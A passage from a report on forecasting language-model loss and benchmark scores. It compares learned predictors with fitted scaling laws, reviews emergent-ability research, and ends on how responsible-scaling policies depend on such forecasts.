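Learned predictors do best at choosing settings for a scale the archive already covers. Marin ran 3,737 small Delphi experiments that varied seven optimizer settings under 24 combinations of model width, batch size and number of tokens. Li and Liu hid every result from one combination, had each predictor rank that combination's settings using the results from the other 23, and repeated this for all 24.

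They scored the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is exactly right and about 0 when it is no better than random.

| Predictor | Mean rank correlation | Mean absolute error in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.967 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | 0.875 | 0.100 |
| Quadratic formula | 0.820 | 0.143 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.735 | 0.141 |

Nearest neighbours and the quadratic formula, a fitted trend in the settings, had almost the same error, but the formula ranked combinations of settings better. Nearest neighbours probably ranked them poorly because ten settings count towards the distance. Two runs can look close because they agree on several settings that hardly matter, even though they differ in the learning rate, which matters a lot. TabPFN and XGBoost can learn to ignore such agreement.

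The ranking is useful for choosing settings. The settings with the lowest loss predicted by TabPFN had a final loss on average 0.0038 above the lowest measured under the same conditions, compared with 0.0254 for XGBoost. However, a predictor can rank settings well without predicting their losses accurately.

### Models larger than any in the archive

Four of the collections have a separate set of larger models for testing. In each table cell, the first number is the mean absolute error in final loss on new runs at model sizes in the predictor's training data, and the second is the error on larger models.

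| Collection | What varies besides scale | Chinchilla formula | XGBoost | NCPL | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | Optimizer settings | 0.0285, 0.0205 | 0.0147, 0.0356 | 0.0115, 0.0189 | 0.0080, 0.0178 |
| StepLaw | Learning rate and batch size | 0.0234, 0.0257 | 0.0103, 0.0226 | 0.0096, 0.0204 | 0.0063, 0.0227 |
| Marin-MoE | Number and use of experts | 0.0574, 0.0579 | Not tested | 0.0338, 0.0595 | 0.0160, 0.0187 |
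| DataDecide | Data recipe | 0.0797, 0.1102 | 0.0136, 0.0202 | 0.1023, 0.1247 | 0.0105, 0.0178 |

In the Marin row, XGBoost had about half the formula's error at familiar sizes but 1.7 times its error on larger models, which fits the simple story about comparables and trends. The other collections don't show this reversal. On StepLaw, XGBoost was still more accurate on larger models, though its lead shrank from 56% to 12%. On DataDecide, it was far more accurate at both familiar and larger sizes, because the formula doesn't account for data recipes.

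XGBoost's error rose by a factor of 2.4 on Marin, 2.2 on StepLaw and 1.5 on DataDecide when the models got larger. The formula's error rose by at most 38%, and on Marin it fell. So a developer can't assume that a predictor will be as accurate at the next size up as it was at familiar sizes, even if it remains the better choice there.

TabPFN had the lowest error at familiar sizes on all four collections. The errors were closer on larger models, where NCPL beat TabPFN on StepLaw. NCPL's developers reported an error of 0.0168 on Marin, which is also slightly lower than TabPFN's. The NCPL results in the last two rows are a weak test of the method because NCPL had no field for experts or data recipes.

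The formula does poorly partly because it uses only parameters and tokens, sometimes with a term for the learning rate, while the runs in the collections differ in other ways by design. On Marin-MoE, a formula that accounts for how sparsely a model uses its experts had an error of 0.0350 on larger models, compared with 0.0579 for the plain formula. TabPFN's error was lower still, at 0.0187.

These tests also don't extrapolate very far. On DataDecide, the predictors learned from models of up to 530 million parameters and forecast models of 750 million and one billion, less than twice the largest size they learned from. A developer planning a frontier run from small pilots has to extrapolate much further, closer to Delphi's factor of 333 in compute.

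To improve the StepLaw forecasts, Li and Liu used small neural networks to estimate the best learning rate and batch size for each combination of model size and token count. They then gave TabPFN each configuration's distance from those estimates. Its error on larger models fell by 29%, but any change at sizes already in its data was too small to be sure of. Li and Liu required the networks' estimates to follow a power law in model size, so a fitted trend again supplied part of the extrapolation.

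A model's distance from past runs also gives a rough warning that its forecast may be inaccurate. The team measured how far each larger model was from its ten nearest past runs in TabPFN's internal representation of the records. More distant models tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.39 to 0.45 on the three collections tested. The largest StepLaw models were the most distant and the worst predicted. Correlations of this size leave many exceptions, so a short distance doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

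A small archive can be useful. With a tenth of the Marin and StepLaw records (323 runs), TabPFN's errors at familiar sizes were 0.0197 on Marin and 0.0131 on StepLaw, both lower than the formula's errors with all the records.

### Forecasting benchmark scores on DataDecide

DataDecide includes models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to one billion parameters, trained on each of 25 data recipes, so it can be used to test forecasts of scores as well as loss. Li and Liu used results from models of up to 530 million parameters, including scores from partway through training, to predict the average accuracy of the 750-million and one-billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice tests. Their predictions had a mean absolute error of 1.62 percentage points with TabPFN and 3.40 with XGBoost.

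| | TabPFN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 750 million parameters | 0.78 | 1.26 |
| One billion parameters | 2.46 | 5.53 |

Most of the error comes from the larger size. The published scores for the 750-million-parameter models stop at 41% of their planned training, by which point they had used about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP by the usual formula. The 530-million-parameter models in the archive had used about 1.5 × 10^20. These forecasts therefore extrapolated in model size but not in compute, and they turned out well.

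About 84% of the one-billion-parameter models' scores were higher than the best score in the team's original set of examples, so a plain average of neighbours would have been too low for all of those. XGBoost's error was 5.53 points, which suggests that this limit can cause large errors even for a modest increase in model size. TabPFN's mean absolute error was smaller, at 2.46 points, but nearly all of that error came from underestimates, and its forecasts were too low by 2.44 points on average.

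The 1.62 figure also came from a second attempt. The team's first version used only scores from near the end of each past run and had an error of 2.51 points on the same held-out models. The revised version added scores from earlier in those runs, and the team used only the smaller models to decide how many to add. The team revised the method carefully, but a developer forecasting a new run has to rely on the first attempt.

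TabPFN's error varied widely across the ten tests in the average, from 0.54 points on MMLU to 5.52 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. MMLU scores were easy to predict because every run in the collection used less than 10^21 FLOP, and below that level Marin's models still score close to 25% on the test, which is chance.

### Removing the data recipe

Forecasts on DataDecide also depended heavily on knowing the training data. When Li and Liu removed the data recipe from the records, TabPFN's error in predicting the final loss of larger models rose more than sixfold, from 0.0178 to 0.1117. For whole loss curves, the error rose nearly eightfold.

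Model size explains 97.6% of the variation in loss across the collection, but among models of the same size, the recipe explains 99.2%. A summary across all sizes would hide the recipe's effect. A developer that has already fixed the size of its next model needs the second figure, and relying on a comparable model trained on a different recipe could mislead it badly.

Every recipe in the test also appeared in the archive at smaller sizes, so the test covered only predictions for known recipes at larger sizes. Li and Liu list predicting unfamiliar recipes as an open problem. When they gave TabPFN only records from Marin and StepLaw, with no DataDecide runs, its error was 0.1119, about the same as with the recipe removed. In this test, a large archive of other people's runs therefore did not replace a few small runs on the recipe being predicted.

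New proportions of familiar kinds of text are easier to predict, because a predictor can compare the percentages. In a separate test at fixed model sizes, TabPFN predicted the losses from unseen mixtures of five kinds of text with about 20 to 40% less error than the best formula. Formulas did better than TabPFN on mixtures of two kinds, where one formula was more than twice as accurate, and at three of the four model sizes in another collection. A flexible predictor probably has less to discover when there are only two kinds of text.

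Marin uses a predictor of this type to choose its training data. The team sorted its documents into 200 groups by topic and quality, then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the groups (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). It fitted a regression that estimates benchmark performance from each group's share of the mixture, and used the regression to guide the final mixture. The regression only has to identify a good mixture, so it doesn't need to forecast the large model's score accurately.

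### The forecast for Marin's 535-billion-parameter run

Li and Liu forecast results that were not yet known only once, for Marin's Hero Run. Marin had first trained a ladder of four smaller models, which ranged from 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters according to *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu. The ladder used about 1% of the 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP planned for the full run.

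Marin's official law has this form:

L = 1.5 + A × C^(−α)

The team fitted A and α to the four ladder runs separately at each stage of training, so the law predicts the big run's loss 10% of the way through, for example, from the ladder runs' losses at the same point. L is the loss on Paloma, a collection of test texts from many sources. The team gave TabPFN the same ladder records after subtracting the 1.5 from each loss and taking the logarithm. On that scale a power law is a straight line, so the fitted law again helped TabPFN.

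Given only the ladder, TabPFN had a larger error than the official law over the 14 readings (0.0788 against 0.0576). This is the relevant comparison for a forecast made before training. Four runs are enough to estimate two constants, but they are very little data for a flexible predictor.

TabPFN's much lower error of 0.0216 came from adding five readings from the first 3.84% of the run. The official law didn't use those readings, and a version of it shifted to match them might have closed much of the gap. Li and Liu acknowledge that the test doesn't show whether the ladder contributed anything once the early readings were available.

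The official law's error is also hard to interpret because Marin expected to beat its forecast. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the prediction as a lower bound on performance, since the team planned to keep improving the model during the run. A loss below the forecast would therefore be partly a success, but mean absolute error counts it as error. At the last of the 14 readings, the loss was 2.2525, about 0.75 above the law's floor of 1.5. An error of 0.0576 is about 8% of that gap.

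The team froze its forecast on 25 August 2026, about five hours before the next reading arrived. It settled the scoring rules only after seeing two of the 14 results, which left some room to choose favourable rules but not to change the forecast. All the readings are of loss in a single run, so the test provides no evidence about benchmark scores or dangerous capabilities.

When Li and Liu checked the public log on 24 September, it listed the run as crashed. The run resumed, and Dial reports that it finished pre-training on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November, almost four weeks before the planned date of 1 December. Li and Liu had forecast a final loss of 2.031, with a 90% interval from 1.850 to 2.455, but they scored only the first 14.61% of training.

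That interval was too wide to be very useful. The loss was 2.2525 at the last scored reading, so the model would have had to get worse over the remaining 85% of training to finish in the top third of the interval. A final loss anywhere in the interval would therefore be weak evidence for the method. Comparing the final loss with the central forecast of 2.031 is more informative, but the result will also reflect the changes Marin made to the data and document length partway through training, which could not have been predicted from the ladder or the first five readings.

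Marin's fitted laws have a better record on completed runs. Besides the 129-billion-parameter model, Dial describes Snowball, a mixture-of-experts model with 67 billion total parameters and 2 billion active, which Marin trained on 10 trillion tokens. Both runs finished within 1% of their loss targets. No learned predictor has a comparable record of forecasts registered before a large run began.

### Predictors that need the start of the run

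Readings from the new run don't always help as much as they did on the Hero Run. On Delphi's seven larger models, giving TabPFN the first 20% of a run cut its average error over the rest by 56%, but improved the forecast for only four of them. Given the same information, XGBoost did slightly better than TabPFN, with an error of 0.0237 against 0.0254. The choice of method seems to matter less once a predictor has data from part of the run.

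*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to benchmark scores. Its predictor, NeuNeu, is a small neural network that learned from 144 training runs with scores on 66 tasks. It takes as input a model's scores so far, the amount of compute between them, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of test text. It predicts the model's score after any further amount of training and gives a range for that score.

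NeuNeu's mean absolute error across the 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 points for S-shaped curves fitted separately to each task to predict score from average loss. But NeuNeu needs data from the first 20% of the run it is predicting, so it can't forecast a model's scores before training. For a run the size of Marin's, that 20% is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the compute used to pre-train Olmo 3 32B.

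The S-shaped curve wasn't tested as a forecast from before training either, because Hu and colleagues gave it the model's true future loss, which a developer would have to predict first. That advantage makes NeuNeu's lower error more impressive, but neither error figure estimates how far off a developer would be when deciding whether to start a run.

About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the curve with a network that takes the run's scores so far as input, and the other 10% came from adding the token probabilities. Giving the network the average loss instead of the token probabilities didn't improve on the scores alone. At least on these tasks, then, a model's early scores on a task predict its later scores better than its overall loss does, but they are the one input that doesn't exist before training.

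NeuNeu's advantage was largest on unfamiliar models. Hu and colleagues tested it on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of any model it was trained on, and on a 7-billion-parameter model that is not a pure Transformer. On these models, the S-shaped curve's error was about four times the curve's own error on repeats of familiar runs, probably because the same loss no longer corresponded to the same score. NeuNeu can correct for some of the difference because its inputs include the new model's scores so far.

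NeuNeu's 80% intervals were also close to their target, containing 77.6% of results. NeuNeu correctly predicted which of two partly trained models would finish with the higher score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the curve. That accuracy can help developers decide which run to continue. All 66 tasks ask the model to choose among given answers, and Hu and colleagues caution that tasks where a model has to write its own answer may scale differently.

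## Abilities that appear abruptly

Forecasts are least reliable when none of the past models can do the task. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The score stays near chance as compute grows, then rises well above chance past some threshold.

Wei and colleagues include a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers among their cases. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, until a model with 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP got some answers right. In Google's LaMDA family, the same rise came at about 10^23 FLOP. The compute threshold therefore depends on the model family as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it.

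People can also misread a score at chance. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Its developers thought the model's design might be the reason and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with much the same design but about eight times GPT-3's compute (2.5 × 10^24 FLOP).

### Why both methods miss the jump

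Suppose three pilots with 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP score 25.3, 24.6 and 25.2 on a test with four options per question, where guessing scores about 25. A nearest-neighbour forecast for a run of 10^24 FLOP is about 25, and it looks precise because the neighbours' scores span less than a point. A straight line fitted to the scores also gives about 25. An S-shaped curve can fit them whether the rise starts at 2 × 10^23 FLOP, at 10^27 or never, because the pilots show no upward trend.

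This happened with real models on MMLU. The table uses scores and compute estimates that Ruan and colleagues collected.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 2.1 × 10^21 | 25.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 6.3 × 10^22 | 27.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 2.4 × 10^23 | 57.0 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 1.5 × 10^22 | 26.3 |
| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 × 10^23 | 30.9 |
| Llama 30B | 2.7 × 10^23 | 58.5 |
| Llama 65B | 5.5 × 10^23 | 63.9 |

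A line through the scores of the two smaller Falcon models predicts about 29 for Falcon 40B, which is 28 points too low. Averaging those scores would be slightly worse.

### When a comparable past the jump helps

Llama 30B used about as much compute as Falcon 40B, and its score had already jumped. Using that score as the forecast for Falcon 40B would have been only 1.5 points too high. A comparable model like this helps because it provides a score from above the threshold, which the developer's own pilot runs cannot.

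The same approach fails badly for BLOOM 176B. Its compute is midway between that of Llama 30B and Llama 65B on a logarithmic scale, so the nearest-neighbour forecast is about 61, or 30 points too high. The corrected Chinchilla curve gives BLOOM 176B and Llama 30B the same loss, about 2.00, so their numbers of parameters and tokens don't explain the gap. The training data is a more likely cause, since BLOOM's covers many languages and MMLU is in English. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models pre-trained on the same data to the same loss have matching capabilities, even with different architectures and tokenisers.

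Different training data can also make an ability appear at lower compute. Pythia 12B and Microsoft's Phi-2 each used about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, but Pythia scored 25.6 on MMLU and Phi-2, which was trained partly on synthetic text, scored 57.9. A developer who predicted Phi-2's score from Pythia's would have expected it to do about as well as random guessing.

Some training and prompting techniques may also help only models above a certain scale. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to reason step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more. In one study, fine-tuning on instructions made models trained with 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less worse at new tasks but improved a model trained with 10^23 FLOP. But other researchers soon got the technique to work in smaller models of a different design. If post-training doesn't help a developer's pilot models, it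 may still help the large model.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many jumps come from the way researchers score answers. If a task needs L correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability p, then:

chance of success ≈ p^L

The formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. That isn't strictly true, but the results resemble published jumps. For a task that needs 20 tokens:

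| Chance that each token is correct | Average number correct out of 20 | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 19.6 | 67% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but a rule that gives credit only for a perfect answer makes the ability seem to appear suddenly. A small test strengthens this effect. On a test of 100 questions, a model like the one in the top row would get every answer wrong about 31% of the time, and the graph would then show zero.

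A forecaster who knows the per-token accuracy can predict larger models' scores much more accurately than one who sees only the final scores. Suppose the rows are four models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, and the forecaster has results for only the two smallest. A straight line through their success rates predicts 23% and 34% for the larger two. The loss per token, −ln p, falls from 0.223 to 0.105 between the two small models. If it keeps falling by the same proportion, the predicted success rates are 37% and 63%, close to the true 36% and 67%. OpenAI used a similar approach to forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval.

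Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on existing GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. Performance seemed to jump when they scored four- and five-digit answers as right or wrong, but it improved smoothly when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance.

They then looked at abilities on BIG-Bench that other researchers had labelled emergent. More than 92% of the jumps appeared under one of two scoring rules: exact match with a target answer, or full credit for giving the correct option the highest probability. This may partly reflect how often tasks use those rules. But when the team rescored LaMDA on tasks that had shown jumps, using the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer, the jumps disappeared.

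### When a smooth measure is not enough

A hidden measure that improves smoothly helps forecasters only if they can calculate it for small models and convert it into the outcome that matters. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six emergent tasks, the loss on correct answers improved while scores were still at chance. This showed that the small models were improving, but it didn't show at what scale their scores would rise.

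The conversion is a known formula in the 20-token example, but it is harder for real tasks. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so the probability a model gives to one reference solution is not its chance of writing a working program. Small errors in estimating per-token accuracy also have a larger effect on longer answers. If an answer needs 100 correct tokens, a per-token accuracy of 0.98 gives a 13% chance of success and 0.99 gives 37%.

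The outcome itself is often all or nothing, and Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that this is true of many measures that matter for policy. An attacker whose program doesn't run gains little from getting 19 of its 20 tokens right. The forecaster then has to predict the jump in success, even if a finer measure would show no jump.

Some jumps also remain under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Like accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score began to improve only after the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. Snell and colleagues saw the same on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small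 Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change suddenly at the same point.

Forecasters could use existing models to estimate the loss at which an ability appears, then use a scaling law to predict whether the planned run will reach that loss. This combines the two methods, but it requires at least one existing model with the ability and training data similar enough for the losses to be comparable.

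The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if its scores jump on a right-or-wrong measure but rise gradually on a finer one. For forecasting, the label matters less than whether small models' results help predict the large model's.

### Identical plans with different results

Random variation between runs can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. They repeated the training from hundreds of random starts with the same data and settings. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could add the 40-digit numbers and one that mostly could not.

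As the models grew, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, while the most common result jumped. A graph with one run per size could therefore look smooth or abrupt depending on the random start. The clusters remained when the team used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule did not cause them. No one-layer model learned to add the longer numbers, so there was also a real minimum size.

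The team found a similar pattern in a language model. Eighty times, it reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5 0.5B to random values, then trained the model further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, some of the models scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format, while the rest scored 25% or more. With the same mixture, the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored about chance or better every time. The experiment only imitates repeated training from scratch, because all the models started from the same pre-trained weights.

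Both forecasting methods have trouble when repeated runs of the same training plan produce two clusters of scores. If 60% of runs would score 80 and the rest would score 25, the average is 58, a score that no run gets. A forecast from the most similar past run describes only one cluster, and a curve fitted to one run per model size may connect results from different clusters. The right forecast is a 60% chance of about 80 and a 40% chance of about 25. Estimating those chances takes many runs, which a developer can afford only for small models.

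### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast than they seem, because they depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets all the remaining 0.6.

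A model can therefore improve and lose a mark. Imagine a small model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and each wrong answer 0.01. A larger model gives the right answer 0.10 but gives one tempting wrong answer 0.12. The right answer has become five times as likely, which lowers the task loss, but the score on that question has fallen from 1 to 0. (These probabilities don't add up to one because the model could also continue with text that isn't on the list.)

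One study measured how much each scoring step reduces predictability, using 12 benchmarks and five existing model families. For every question, it calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's score. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. That share fell to about 40% when the probabilities were rescaled so that the listed options added up to one, and it fell further when answers were scored as right or wrong.

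Using the Brier score did not make performance predictable again, because that score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. This qualifies the earlier LaMDA result, since a continuous score can make a graph look smooth without making the next model's score easy to forecast.

Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem either, because a shift of probability from one wrong option to another can change the model's answer without any opposite change elsewhere to cancel it. The probability of wrong options generally rises with compute too, probably because they are plausible text that a better model also learns to expect. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster would need a separate trend for each wrong option on each question, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf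 and colleagues leave open whether anyone can fit such trends reliably.

This helps explain why the two-step method can predict task loss well and still mispredict the score, since its sigmoid includes no information about the wrong answers.

### How often scores improve smoothly

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* found predictable scaling on 18 of 46 tasks (39%) from one earlier study. Only some of the other 28 tasks showed abrupt jumps. On the rest, scores fell as the loss improved, went up and down, were too noisy to fit or showed no trend.

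A seemingly minor choice, the text used to measure loss, changed the pattern. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, models trained on two different collections of web text followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages. When they measured it on computer code, one collection looked much better. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, switching from web pages to code reversed which collection looked better.

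Whether a trend appeared also depended on the study's setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down with loss in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used more answer options and different prompts and architecture. BoolQ showed no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss, but showed one in the study with a wider range. A developer whose pilots show no trend should therefore check whether the pilot models differ enough in loss before concluding that the task is unpredictable.

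The 39% comes from one set of models and tasks, so it isn't the probability that a new forecast will succeed. Still, it means a developer should test each task for a smooth trend instead of assuming one.

### Observational scaling laws on emergent tasks

Ruan and colleagues tested whether pooling data from many model families could reveal the start of a rise in performance that data from one family would not show. They chose four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

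For the two language tasks, the researchers fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and held out 30 models trained with more. Many models below that limit could do the arithmetic tasks almost perfectly, so they cut the limit to a quarter for the arithmetic tasks. They also removed the GSM8K mathematics test from the benchmarks used to measure general capability.

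The forecasts were accurate on all four tasks, and much better than those from compute alone. With so many models, the supposed jumps turned out to be steep but smooth S-shaped curves. The curve for unscrambling words is at about 9% at the compute limit and reaches 50% at about 13 times that compute, measured on the Llama 2 scale.

The team published its formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models released since then, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts matched the results well, so it is unlikely that the team had just fitted its formulas to results it already had. But the formulas used each new model's own scores on standard benchmarks, so the tests don't measure the error in forecasting those scores before training.

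The method also needs some models that score at least slightly above chance. The prediction intervals were wide on the Persian questions because very few models did. The forecast was less accurate for converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, possibly because the standard benchmarks don't measure that skill well. When the team fitted compute trends within a single model family, the trends for Qwen1.5 and OPT each gave an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another.

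### Fine-tuning small models to bring the jump forward

Snell and colleagues studied the harder case, in which every available model scores at chance. They found that fine-tuning a small model on a task lets it rise above chance at a higher pre-training loss than it otherwise would, and that using more examples makes the rise come earlier in scaling. They could therefore observe the jump in small fine-tuned models and use it to estimate the point in scaling at which a model without fine-tuning would make the same jump.

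They modelled the score as flat until the loss reaches a threshold, then rising in a straight line:

score = floor + slope × max(L* − L, 0)

L is the pre-training loss and L* is the loss at which the score begins to rise. The threshold changes with n, the number of fine-tuning examples:

L*(n) = c + k × (ln n)^a

The team estimated the constants c, k and a from many fine-tuned models, then set n to the small number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the threshold for a model without fine-tuning. The approach is a fitted trend, but its inputs include the amount of fine-tuning data as well as the quality of the model.

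The team backtested the method on partly trained versions of OpenLLaMA, an open copy of Meta's Llama. They fitted the formula to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model and checked the forecasts against the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models. A forecast counted as successful if the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. The next table shows how much more compute the first model past the threshold used than the best model in the earliest successful fit.

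| Task | How far ahead the forecast worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

A margin of 0.1 in loss is generous at these distances. On MMLU, the earliest successful forecast used models trained with up to about 10^22 FLOP, and the first model past the threshold used about 5 × 10^22. The corrected Chinchilla curve, a rough guide to these models, puts the difference in loss at about 0.08 to 0.10, so a forecaster who simply guessed that the jump was about to happen might also have passed. The forecasts that used all the 3-billion-parameter versions were often off by much less than 0.1, so the method seems informative, but the factor of 4.3 is probably its upper limit in these tests.

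A factor of four is less than one year's growth in frontier compute. It is also much smaller than the 1,000-fold gap in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, which covered only problems that small models could sometimes solve.

Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. Even the largest of the three Llama 2 models solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. After fine-tuning all three, the team predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 billion to 500 billion. The forecast assumes that Meta would keep using the Llama 2 data, so the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, which had a different data mixture, was not a fair test.

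A developer could use this method before a large run, since all the models it needs come from one small pre-training run. But the method also needs training examples for the task, which may be hard to obtain for a dangerous capability. Fine-tuning on those examples would also make a model more dangerous. Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

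### Warnings during training

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when a model would learn induction during a training run by tracking an earlier change inside the model. Induction is the skill of continuing a repeated pattern by finding where the current token appeared before and copying what followed it. Models usually first develop a component that attends to the previous token, so Howe used the strength of that component as an early sign of induction.

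Howe trained 30 two-layer Transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random starts. The skill appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The time of the warning had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the time the skill appeared. The median warning came 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of training. A rule based on training loss had the same correlation, but its median warning came only 50 steps ahead, even with its threshold chosen in hindsight.

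The warning also worked on new models, using a rule Howe had fixed in advance. Forecast intervals 300 steps wide contained the result in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. In those tests, there were no false alarms from models that Howe had deliberately prevented from learning the skill.

The rule failed in a language designed to trigger false alarms. Attending to the previous token was useful there for another reason, and the warning sign appeared in all ten models that could never learn induction. Requiring the model's behaviour to show early signs of the skill at the same time removed the false alarms. Howe also found that a fixed lead of 975 steps stops working when the learning rate changes, because the warning comes about 84% of the way through the time the skill takes to appear.

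The warning sign exists only in a partly trained model, so it can't provide a forecast before training. If the same proportion held for a skill that appeared on day 45 of a large run, the warning would come on about day 38. A week might be enough to pause the run and test the model, but not to build safeguards that take years. Howe also says the results don't establish that the method works on frontier models. The method needs a known warning sign, and most of the abilities that worry safety researchers don't have one.

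In one narrow case, comparable models were better than fitted trends for predicting, before training, when an ability would appear. Howe examined five sets of Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters, and all of them acquired induction at about 2.1 billion tokens. They had the same batch size and context length, so a developer could have used the timing in one to predict the timing in the others. The public checkpoints are too far apart in training for a finer comparison.

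### Which jumps each method has predicted

The record depends mainly on what earlier models can already do.

| Situation | Comparable past models | Fitted trends |
|---|---|---|
| Small models sometimes succeed | Too low for a larger run unless a neighbour has already improved | OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on most groups of HumanEval problems from models with a thousandth of its compute |
| Small models are at chance, but other developers' models have made the jump | Accurate for Falcon 40B on MMLU, 30 points too high for BLOOM 176B | Ruan and colleagues were accurate on four tasks, using the new models' own benchmark scores |
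| No available model has made the jump | No forecast of it is possible | Snell and colleagues succeeded at up to 4.3 times the compute in backtests |
| The same plan can succeed or fail | One past run can't give the odds | Zhao, Qin and colleagues measured the odds in small models, but did not forecast them for a large one |
| Larger models have been getting worse | The neighbours' scores would be too low if the trend reversed | Extending the trend would have been wrong for GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect |

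None of these forecasts was for a dangerous capability. If a developer's pilot models and every comparable model fail at a dangerous task, neither method can rule out that the next model will succeed. Fine-tuning the pilots might show that a jump is close, but a negative result would apply only to models trained with slightly more compute, and would not account for a change in the training data.

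## How safety commitments use comparisons and trends

Several AI companies have promised to strengthen their safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability that the company defines in advance. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. To keep these promises, a company has to know when a model is nearing a threshold. Most of the rules rely on tests of a model that is at least partly trained, and very few rely on a forecast made before training.

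### Anthropic's 4-times rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, had the most precise rule. Testing a model fully for dangerous capabilities could take about a month, so Anthropic first checked whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model qualified if it improved on automated tests in risky domains by a factor of four or more in Effective Compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Otherwise it needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order it.

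Effective Compute expresses a gain in performance as the amount of extra training compute that would have produced it. If f is a fitted trend that gives the baseline model's performance at any amount of compute, C is the baseline's actual compute and P is the new model's performance, then the gain is the factor K that solves:

f(K × C) = P

For the three invented models in the section on comparables, the score rises 25.8 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a fourfold increase raises it by 25.8 × log10(4), or about 15.5 points. A new model that scored 15.5 points higher than the last tested one would trigger full testing whatever the cause of the gain, including better data alone.

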